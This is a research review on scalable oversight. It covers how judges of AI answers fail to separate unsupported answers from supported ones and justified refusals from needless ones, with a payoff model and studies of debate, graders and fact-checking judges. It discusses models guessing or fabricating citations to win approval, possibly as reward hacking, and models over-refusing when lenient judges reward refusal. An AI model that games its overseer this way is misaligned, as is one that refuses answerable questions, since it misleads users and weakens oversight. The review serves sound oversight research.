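# Overseers who cannot tell an unsupported answer from a supported one

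## What is an unsupported answer, and what is an overseer asked to judge?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people or models who check their work. Developers train language models partly by having a judge approve some responses and making that kind more common. If the judge cannot tell good responses from bad ones, training may produce answers that only sound right. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to help the weaker judge, such as a debate between two models, a critic that looks for flaws, or a check on each step of the reasoning. They usually ask whether the judge ends up with the correct answer under these schemes, but sometimes the available evidence supports no answer, and the right response is to decline.

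*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks a language model who the CEO of Procter & Gamble (P&G) is and supplies some passages about the consumer goods company's products and partnerships. None of the passages names the CEO, but the model may still produce a name because its training data links one to the company. Suppose it replies "Jon Moeller" in a fluent sentence that cites one of the passages. The overseer has to approve or reject that reply.

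### Supported, true and refuted

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for support. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", interpreting *s* as of a given time. "According to these passages, Jon Moeller is the CEO of P&G" fails the test because the passages don't identify the company's CEO. The test doesn't assess whether the passages are reliable, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

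An answer's truth depends on the world, and it can change while the evidence stays the same. Jon Moeller was P&G's CEO from 2021 through 2025, and Shailesh Jejurikar took over on January 1, 2026 (Wahba, 2026, *How is P&G's CEO getting inflation-weary shoppers to pay more?*). The reply "Jon Moeller" was therefore true in December 2025 and false in January 2026, though it was unsupported in both months.

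An answer can be right without support in several ways. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists some: a model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, it may happen to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question, and it may fill a gap in the passages with a fact it learned in training. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, accordingly scores correctness (whether the response contains the expected answer) separately from faithfulness (whether the evidence the model had supports its claims).

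A claim is refuted when the evidence supports its denial, so a claim that merely lacks support has not been refuted. Passages about diapers do not show that Moeller is *not* the CEO, and a judge who says they do has made an unsupported claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the packet held only passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned "a prank website called React 365", which had nothing to do with animals. The system used one model in several roles. In two of them the model quoted the passage accurately, but as evidence against the claim. In a third, as auditor, it agreed, and the system declared the claim refuted.

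Joren and colleagues consider the whole question rather than single statements. They call the context sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. A judge can apply this definition without knowing the true answer. The definition also separates two cases that need different corrections. If the passages name Jejurikar and the model says Moeller, the answer is unsupported and the judge should want a different answer, but if the passages name nobody, the judge should want a refusal.

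A refusal here is a response that declines to answer for lack of support, which many papers call abstention. It is justified when the available evidence supports no answer. The term excludes declining because an answer could do harm. Its boundary is somewhat unclear, since *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that does not answer directly, including one that gives caveats or a partial answer.

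It can also be unclear whether a statement is supported. One example in Rashkin and colleagues pairs the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the statement that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, so two careful judges could disagree about whether the running times support the statement.

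### Four reasons to decline

The simplest reason an answer can be unsupported is insufficient evidence, which establishes neither a claim nor its denial. A judge who has the question and all of the evidence could in principle detect this, but would have to read everything, because no single quotation proves that support is missing. Partial support is presumably the hardest case. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) constructs the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, which needs three passages together: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Without the last passage, the evidence still includes the right company, person and birthplace, but it no longer supports the claim. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gives such partial evidence its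 own level, between weakly related passages and passages that are just sufficient.

Conflicting evidence gives material support both for a claim and against it. Conflict is easier to demonstrate than missing evidence because two quotations are enough, but the judge must still check that nothing in the evidence resolves it. For example, a 2024 article that names Moeller and a 2026 article that names Jejurikar do not conflict once the reader looks at the dates. Researchers classify conflict differently. Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient, Kirichenko and colleagues have no separate scenario for it, and some fact-checking systems give it its own verdict. Separating conflicting evidence from missing evidence is useful because a good refusal would report the disagreement when evidence conflicts and say what is missing when evidence is absent.

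A question can also rest on a missing or false premise. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. A judge who knows how such doses work can see from the question alone that the weight is needed. This case could also count as insufficient evidence, and Kirichenko and colleagues say that their scenarios overlap. A false premise is harder to spot. "What did P&G's CEO Jon Moeller tell analysts in October 2026?" looks like an ordinary question. A judge can spot the mistake if the passages name Jejurikar as CEO, but must rely on outside knowledge if the passages are only about diapers.

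The last reason to abstain is the model's own ignorance. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, separates reasons that lie in the query from reasons that lie in the model, and holds that a system should also abstain when it is not confident enough or is likely to be wrong. A judge reading the evidence cannot tell whether either is true of the model, only whether the evidence settles the question. If it does, a model that fails to work out the answer may be honest in declining, but its refusal is not justified in the sense used above. This matters for training because a model that could have answered can give the same excuse.

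### What the judge sees and may decide

In a debate, two models or people argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which each debater defends one of two answers to a question about a short story, and exactly one answer is correct. The judge never reads the story but sees the debaters' speeches, which can be up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After each round, the judge assigns a probability to each answer, then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty to continue.

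Consultancy keeps the judge, the question and the two options, but has only one adviser. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. The limits on speeches and quotations double, so the judge gets as much material per round as in a debate. The judge can question the consultant, and the verdict is again a split between A and B. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added a variant in which debaters and consultants choose which answer to argue for.

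In critique, the judge sees a question, a finished response and a critic's report of its flaws, and sometimes the underlying evidence. The judge may approve or reject the response, score it, or choose between two responses. The response can also be a refusal, in which case the critic must either find an answer that the responder missed or agree that there is none.

In process supervision, the judge marks each step of the reasoning, typically as correct or incorrect and in some versions as neutral. In the Acme example without its third passage, a model might write that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, that Alder is in France, and that the founder was therefore born in France. If Alder is in fact in France, the third step is true but no remaining passage supports it, so a judge will object to it only when marking steps for support rather than truth.

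In many of these formats, a refusal to answer cannot win. In the two-answer debate, neither debater argues that the story does not say, and the answer key always names A or B. The judge can enter fifty-fifty, which may be prudent, but the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer. Before the penalty for length, fifty-fifty therefore scores −1 on every question, while 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15. When the judge sees only quotations, a story that doesn't address the point also looks much like a story whose relevant sentence nobody quoted.

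A choice between "correct" and "incorrect" has a different defect, because "incorrect" covers both false answers and unsupported ones. If the answer key contains only answers, a refusal also counts as incorrect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) points out that such scoring gives systems an incentive to guess. The system it presents can support a claim, refute it or abstain. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) further separates a check that is impossible in the given environment ("unavailable") from one that did not finish ("failed"). These additional verdicts help, but they apply to claims, so somebody still has to decide that "not enough information" about a claim means approval for the model that declined to answer.

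### The judge's two errors

When the evidence does not settle a question, a judge can err by approving an unsupported answer, which is one form of false endorsement, or by rejecting a justified refusal. In the P&G case, the judge makes the first error by accepting "Jon Moeller" and the second by marking down "the passages do not name the CEO". A judge who compares the two responses side by side and prefers the name makes both errors at once.

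A good score on answerable questions is little evidence that an overseer will reject unsupported answers or accept justified refusals. Suppose a judge approves whichever answer fits the passages best and rejects any response that contains no answer. This judge scores 100% on a test where one option always has support and the others have none. On questions without a supported answer, the same judge approves an unsupported answer whenever one is offered and rejects every refusal. The test required only a comparison between answers, so the judge never needed a standard for whether the best one was good enough.

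A judge's prior knowledge can hide the same weakness. A judge who knows who runs P&G may approve answers because they are true, without looking for support. As long as the test passages are accurate and contain the answer, the score is the same whether the judge checks for truth or for support. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by using fictional stories that judges could know almost nothing about beforehand. But using fictional stories does not address the habit of picking the better of two answers, since every question in their debates had a correct answer.

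To reward only justified refusals, the judge has to distinguish packets that support an answer from packets that don't. Approving every refusal would fix both errors, but the judge would then also approve a model that declines when the passages name the CEO in the first line, and a model could safely win approval by refusing every question.

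## How accurate must a judge be before refusing pays?

A judge's errors can push a model toward guessing or toward declining everything, depending on the errors' relative sizes. A simple payoff model with invented numbers illustrates this. It assumes that training makes a response more common the more often the judge approves it.

Four rates describe the judge. On questions without a supported answer, the judge approves an unsupported answer with probability *b* (a false endorsement rate) and a refusal with probability *r*. On answerable questions, it approves an answer with average probability *A* and a refusal with probability *f*. *A* is an average because the model gets some answerable questions wrong. For example, if 90% of the model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 85% of the correct answers and 35% of the incorrect ones, then *A* = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8.

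Suppose the model puts the probability that a question has no supported answer at *u*. Refusing then wins approval with probability *ur* + (1 − *u*)*f*, and answering with probability *ub* + (1 − *u*)*A*. Refusing pays when

*u*(*r* − *b*) > (1 − *u*)(*A* − *f*).

The left side is the approval that a refusal gains if the question has no supported answer, and the right side is what it loses if the question has one, each weighted by its probability. If *r* > *b* and *A* > *f*, refusing pays once *u* exceeds the threshold

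*u*\* = (*A* − *f*) / ((*A* − *f*) + (*r* − *b*)).

The model doesn't have to calculate any of this. For a group of questions it can't tell apart, *u* can be the share that lack a supported answer, and training will favor whichever response gets more approval across the group.

### Worked cases

A perfect judge approves every correct answer and justified refusal and nothing else, so *r* = 1 and *b* = *f* = 0. If the model gets 80% of answerable questions right, *A* = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Even under this judge, a model that estimates a 40% chance that nothing supports an answer should still answer, because answering is approved 48% of the time and refusing 40%. Unsupported answers and needless refusals both score zero, so a designer who thinks unsupported answers are worse would have to add an explicit penalty for them.

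For a weak judge with *A* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2, *r* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If a question is equally likely to have a supported answer or not, the judge approves an answer 60% of the time and a refusal only 40%. Training would therefore favor answering many questions that probably have no supported answer.

A third judge approves every kind of refusal 90% of the time. If *A* is still 0.8 and *b* is still 0.4, no answer can do as well as a refusal, whatever *u* is, so the best policy is to always refuse.

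| Judge | *b* | *r* | *A* | *f* | Refusing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | *u* > 0.44 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | *u* > 0.75 |
| Approves any refusal at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | *u* > 0.50 |
| Approves any refusal at 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | always |
| Never approves a refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | never |

The judge that approves all refusals at a rate of 0.6 cannot tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, yet its threshold is lower than the weak judge's and close to the perfect judge's. Because this judge still approves answers more often when they have support, a flat approval rate for refusals produces selective refusing as long as it lies between *b* and *A*. An increase in a model's refusals therefore does not prove that its judge has become better at recognizing missing evidence, since the judge may only have become more lenient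 toward refusals.

How accurate the judge must be therefore depends on how well the model can tell which questions have supported answers. With *A* − *f* fixed at 0.6, a model that is 90% sure a question has no supported answer gains by refusing if *r* exceeds *b* by 0.07. If the model is only 50% sure, the gap has to exceed 0.6. Below *u* = 0.375, no judge could make refusing worthwhile, because the gap would have to be larger than 1.

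Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rate or Fate?*, which analyzes reinforcement learning with a grader that approves some wrong solutions and rejects some correct ones. They define *J* as the approval rate for correct solutions minus the approval rate for wrong ones. In their mathematical model of training on a single prompt, training eliminates wrong solutions if *J* is positive and makes them dominant if *J* is negative. The size of *J* affects only the speed. They reproduced this reversal by training a small language model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors.

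On a question without support, refusing is correct and answering is wrong, so *J* corresponds to *r* − *b*. On an answerable question, it corresponds to *A* − *f*. If the result carries over, a model that could always tell the two kinds of question apart would need only *r* > *b* and *A* > *f*, and even the weak judge would eventually train it to refuse only the questions without support. If the model cannot tell them apart, the sizes of these differences also matter, because approval lost on one kind of question offsets approval gained on the other.

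*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found training fairly tolerant of errors. With the rates of wrongly approved and wrongly rejected solutions each set between 5% and 30%, the best average unit-test score in each run stayed between 0.87 and 0.91. It fell to 0.78 when both rates were 50%. A grader with those error rates provides no information about which solutions are correct, so the 0.78 presumably reflects in large part what the model could already do. Nearly all the settings were run only once. Both projects also graded code, where random errors are a poor substitute for the errors of a judge misled by a fluent answer.

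### Grading that gives refusals nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study the case in which refusals earn no credit. They trace false statements to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance because most tests reward guessing.

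A grader is binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, scores at least one response 1, and scores every refusal 0. The model is given these rules but not which response earns the 1. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, some response has a positive chance of scoring 1, while a refusal always scores 0, so refusing is never optimal. In the payoff model, a binary grader corresponds to *r* = *f* = 0, and the condition for refusing becomes −*ub* > (1 − *u*)*A*, which cannot hold because neither *b* nor *A* is negative.

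If a judge gives credit only for correct answers, guessing scores better on average than refusing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses September 10. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while refusing always scores zero. The summary also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although o4-mini made almost three times as many errors.

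Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for refusals. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10. Its rubric suggests that a refusal may score below a decent response containing false statements. A later version by the same four researchers went to *Nature* as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which is also the title of Georgia Tech's announcement.

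When the issue is support, the result is narrower than it may look. It requires every question to have an answer that scores 1, so it does not cover a test whose key lists "the evidence does not say" as the right response. It also concerns truth rather than support, so an unsupported answer that happens to be true counts as a success. For an overseer who cares about support, every such answer adds to *b*.

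### Does grading explain the guessing?

One objection is that most models are not trained on benchmark scores. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that common benchmarks favor guessing. On a four-choice test such as MMLU, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and a refusal earns nothing. But he distinguishes the reward used in training from the scores used to compare finished models. Changing a benchmark's scoring affects the comparison, but it affects training only if developers also train on that benchmark. He concludes that changing the scoring is necessary but not sufficient.

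*Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post responding to the abstract and introduction of Kalai and colleagues' paper, asks why leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb. The post's author put the paper's birthday question to several models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they did not know. DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times, but admitted ignorance when the prompt offered that option. Kalai and colleagues can fairly reply that they claim only that binary grading makes progress harder, and that developers can still train for honesty in other ways, but this leaves the size of the effect unknown.

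Incentive is also hard to separate from inability. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions that asked for well-known sources, obscure but real ones, or sources that do not exist. The study compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with models trained further. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models.

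This is what we would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. However, Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and that pattern did not appear in the original twelve models or in the full set of fifteen after three were added. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

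A third objection bears most directly on oversight. *Paper close reading* suggests that the paper conflates what the model doesn't know with what the grader doesn't know. A grader who cannot spot a plausible falsehood will reinforce it, even if the model could have done better. The payoff model covers this case because *b* includes the judge's mistakes as well as lucky guesses. It also shows that giving refusals some credit may not be enough to make refusing the better choice. If the weak judge approved 30% of justified refusals, up from none, *r* would still be below *b* = 0.4, so answering would remain better at every value of *u*.

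Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) presents a model in which a competent expert learns the answer if the question is solvable, an incompetent one never learns anything, and both want to look competent. If the employer later finds out only whether the expert's answer was right, an expert without an answer does better to guess, because the guess may be right and a wrong guess looks no worse than admitting ignorance.

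The incentive changes if the employer finds out whether the question was solvable. A competent expert can then safely say "I don't know" to an unsolvable question, while an incompetent one cannot tell which questions are unsolvable and risks exposure by answering one. This makes honest admissions possible if the employer also checks the answer or the expert cares at least a little about the resulting decision. Backus and Little suggest that other experts could check whether a question is solvable without trying to answer it. In the terms used here, such a check lets *r* rise without raising *f*. But a weaker overseer may have no way to find out, even afterward, whether the evidence was sufficient.

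Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions, but models may not respond to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points between 0.1 and 100. At a penalty of 10, answering makes sense only if the model is at least 91% confident. The models kept answering almost every question at every penalty. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini's average score under penalties of 10 or more, rescaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. The score would have been −0.09 if a simple rule had made it refuse whenever its stated confidence was too low. But these models had finished training, so the experiment shows only that they did not adapt to an incentive described in a prompt, not what they would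 learn if the penalty were part of their training.

### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment must measure all four rates to show whether a judge makes selective refusal worthwhile. If every question has a correct answer and the model cannot refuse, as in the two-answer debates described earlier, the results can provide some information about *A* but none about *b*, *r* or *f*. Adding questions without support gives *b*, and letting the model refuse them gives *r*.

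Researchers could easily overlook *f*, because measuring it means showing the judge refusals to questions that do have an answer. Consider a judge who looks good on unsupported questions, with *A* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4. If *f* is 0.1, refusing scores better than answering only when *u* is above 0.58, but if *f* is 0.9, refusing always scores better. Both versions of this judge would get the same results on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. If the judge always chooses between one answer and one refusal, *r* and *f* are the only rates needed, since *b* = 1 − *r* and *A* = 1 − *f*.

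Small samples can also leave the threshold uncertain. Suppose researchers estimate the weak judge's *r* and *b* from 100 separate judgments each. The 95% confidence interval for *r* − *b* runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. Even if they knew *A* − *f* exactly, the threshold could lie between 0.64 and 0.90.

Finally, *b* depends on how the unsupported answers are produced. Naboulsi trained a preference model (a program that predicts which of two responses a judge would favor) on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the output of further-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates may drift as the model and the grader change together. An experiment that measures *b* on careless or randomly chosen wrong answers will therefore probably underestimate it for a model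 trained against the same judge.

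## Can a judge on its own see that the evidence settles nothing?

Before adding a debate or a critic, an overseer needs to know how well the judge does alone. A simple way to test this is to give a model a claim and all the evidence, and let it answer that the evidence settles nothing. Xu (2026) ran such a test in *Cherry-pick Override* and found that judges often pick a side anyway, even when the prompt warns them against it.

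### Four verdicts

Xu's judges decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough. "Directional overcommitment" means choosing "supports" or "refutes" when the correct verdict is that the evidence conflicts or is not enough. When the evidence conflicts, Xu calls the error "cherry-pick override" and treats it separately because the judge already had both sides, so better search can't fix it.

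The labels come from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims. Annotators turned published fact-checks into questions and answers with sources, then gave each claim a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, gave a second verdict. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and claims that still had differing verdicts were dropped. In the test portion, 62% of claims are labelled refuted, 25.5% supported, 6.3% conflicting and 6.2% lacking enough evidence.

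Besides conflicting evidence in the sense used so far, the conflict label covers claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Choosing between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" also takes judgment. Annotators may mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, because so much is known about her and none of it connects her to Canada. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, uses a stricter rule, under which only an explicit contradiction counts as refutation. Without that rule, a naive judge treats a claim as refuted when the evidence simply doesn't mention it. A judge who followed the rule would presumably say that the evidence about Shakira is insufficient.

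Developers had little reason to work on the two rare labels. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) dropped both because guessing "supported" or "refuted" scored better. Its two-label versions reached 70% to 72% accuracy, while its four-label version reached 41.5%. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive, but here the developers themselves removed the option to decline. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) still tried to detect conflict and reported scores near zero for that label.

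### How often judges pick a side

Xu tested judges on 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 labelled conflicting, 35 labelled insufficient and 100 with evidence on one side only. The judges received the annotators' questions and answers, so they could not have missed the evidence on one side because of a poor search. A second set of 250 claims, VitaminC-Mixed, includes 100 artificial conflicts, each made by joining a supporting and a refuting sentence from Wikipedia.

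The original judge was a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini that decided by majority vote. Xu then tested four newer models individually, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible. All of them got a prompt that encourages use of the conflict label. It lists four situations that call for the label, including a claim that is partly true and partly false, and a claim that is literally true but leaves out important context. It forbids reducing such cases to "refuted" and gives three worked examples, all labeled "conflicting". The table shows how often the judges picked a side when they shouldn't have.

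| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, insufficient | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-judge panel | 18.7% | 17.1% | 30% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36% | 48% |

The error is not limited to conflicting evidence, and no model is reliably best. gpt-oss-120b has the worst rate on AVeriTeC's conflicts and the best on the artificial ones. The AVeriTeC figures for insufficient evidence are rough because they cover only 35 claims, so a rate of 8.6% is three claims.

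The results depend heavily on the prompt. When Xu replaced it with a neutral one that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the single judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims. Xu therefore calls the rates in the table a lower bound. The paper is inconsistent about how the prompt affected false reports of conflict. In describing the method, Xu says that judges wrongly reported conflict less often with the neutral prompt, but later credits the detailed prompt with fewer false reports. The first version seems more likely, because including arguments for a label in the prompt should make judges choose that label more often.

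To apply the payoff model to these results, suppose an overseer approves a refusal whenever the panel says "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On AVeriTeC, it would approve 81% of justified refusals where the evidence conflicts and 83% where it is insufficient. The panel picked a side on 113 claims in all, which leaves 21 of the 100 one-sided claims on which it picked neither side and the overseer would approve a needless refusal. So *r* is a little over 0.8 and *f* is 0.21, which means the overseer can usually tell a justified refusal from a needless one. With the neutral prompt, the single judges' *r* on conflicting claims would be only about 0.4. The false endorsement rate *b* remains unknown, because Xu counts "supports" and "refutes" together and only "supports" would endorse an unsupported answer. The judges also didn't see an actual answer or refusal, so any preference for assertive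 wording could not have affected them.

A judge seems to notice missing evidence much more easily when the passages it is given are off topic. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues used a small open model to check 65 Wikipedia claims labelled as lacking enough information. The system got 49 right when it searched a small store of annotated passages. The store held nothing on the subject for 39 of the claims, and the system got only one of those wrong. When it could search all of Wikipedia, and so found pages on the subject, it got 14 of the 65 right. Nearly all the errors were "supported" or "refuted" verdicts. Some of the new passages may have settled claims that the annotators had left open, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

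*InteGround* (2025) found a similar weakness in language models, which tended to classify partly complete evidence as establishing the claim, apparently because they filled the gap from their own knowledge. Adding the verdicts of a stricter, specialised classifier helped them spot incomplete evidence but made them worse at recognising sufficient evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence in their study of fact-checking roles, they did not count every decided verdict as an error, because a model may answer from memory.

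Newer models do not necessarily do better. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), a test using first-person video, includes 72 questions for which the right response is that the evidence is insufficient. GPT-6 Astra gave that response on three of them, and most other models on none or one. Video is a different task from reading a packet of text, but the result gives reason to doubt that general progress has removed the problem.

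### Seeing a conflict and acting on it

A judge that picks a side may have overlooked the evidence for the other side, or may have seen it and chosen anyway. To find out which, Xu queried each judge again in a fresh context, with the same claim and evidence but without verdict labels or its first answer. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

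Xu set conditions in advance for trusting this probe. One was that a judge had to recognise at least 70% of the conflicts it had reported in the first round. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met the conditions. gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 recognised only 56% and 54% of theirs, so Xu drew no conclusion about those two judges.

GPT-5.6 Terra had picked a side on 44 conflicting claims, but in the probe it reported evidence on both sides for 29 of them (66%). Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of 45 (62%). A general tendency to say yes does not explain these results, because on one-sided claims that the models had judged correctly, they reported evidence on both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

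In another experiment, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33 and had listed evidence against its verdict for 23 of them.

Xu concludes that the two models can recognise the conflict but do not let it change the verdict. The probe shows that they can find both sides when asked to look but, as Xu acknowledges, not that they had noticed the conflict when they gave the verdict. A model could also find an opposing passage without thinking that it leaves the claim open. One of Xu's main examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a caution about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with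 an average confidence of 0.96. The dataset's label makes this an error, but a careful reader could quote the caution and still answer "refuted".

The probe is less informative about missing evidence. The four judges reported evidence on both sides for only 6% to 14% of the claims with insufficient evidence. Xu infers that they can tell absent evidence from conflicting evidence and still pick a side in both cases. But a judge who wrongly thought the evidence supported the claim would also have said it was not two-sided. The probe didn't test whether the judges thought the evidence was sufficient, so it can't show whether they noticed that evidence was missing.

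### What the remedies cost

Offering a conflict label is the most effective remedy. When the only choices were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", the panel picked a side on 88.7% of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims. Adding the conflict label, with a detailed prompt, reduced this to 18.7%. Xu then tried several ways to lower it further.

| Rule for the panel | Picks a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
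|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Pick a side only at 0.90 average confidence | 10.7% | 65% |
| Separate model checks each part for conflict and can veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Veto and 0.85 confidence | 8.7% | 64% |
| Veto and 0.90 confidence | 6.0% | 56% |

Every rule that prevents more unjustified verdicts also blocks more correct ones, so both *r* and *f* in the payoff model rise. Confidence is a poor filter because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly picked a side (0.90 on average) as when it was right (0.93). In 13 of the 27 wrong verdicts with complete votes, the majority overruled one judge who had declined to pick a side. The other 14 were unanimous, so no rule for counting votes could have caught them.

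Listing the evidence first helped three of the four single judges. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29.3% to 18% (17 fewer errors), but it reported conflict on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9% (11 more errors). gpt-oss-120b's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 48.3% to 38.9% without a rise in false reports of conflict. This is the clearest sign of a judge getting better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones, though its error rate was still high.

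### Are the labels right?

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels being correct. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators redo 100 claims and report agreement of 0.619, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They don't report agreement separately for each label, and a typical set of 100 claims would contain only six or seven conflicting ones anyway.

Xu planned an independent check but finished only a trial round, in which two people labelled 20 claims under the same written rules. One left three claims as conflicting, and the other left two different ones. After discussion, they kept the conflicting label for one of the five. In a separate reading of the claims alone, nine of the 20 had no definite truth conditions, usually because they gave no date or used a vague word such as "unfair". Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong,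 but the trial shows that the rules alone do not produce agreement.

Some of the artificial conflicts in VitaminC-Mixed may pair an old fact with a newer one, like the two articles that name different CEOs of P&G, because the dataset draws its sentence pairs from Wikipedia before and after an edit. If a claim is about a particular date, a judge would be correct to side with the version that was right on that date. Xu has not measured how many pairs are like this.

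The "lower bound" therefore holds only relative to a more neutral prompt. If many of the labels are wrong, the true error rate could be lower. The results also vary with the provider running the model. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through another provider with the same prompt, 22% of its verdicts changed and its rate on conflicting claims fell from 48% to 39%.

### Declining when the evidence is sufficient

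Judges also make the opposite error, declining to rule when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same packets for 215 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted. Depending on the model, the final verdict was "not enough information" on 17 to 82 of them, but nobody checked whether those packets were sufficient. In another part of the study, where the researchers did trace the evidence, a small model declined on 15 claims although it had everything the annotators had used. Some of these verdicts do not look like mistakes. For instance, the evidence against the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film was that it is a science-fiction film, and a film can be both.

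*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion is true or false given some facts. With only those two options, the models got 79.4% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell to 59.5%. The researchers then removed that option from the problems the models had answered "Unknown", and the models got about 66% of them right.

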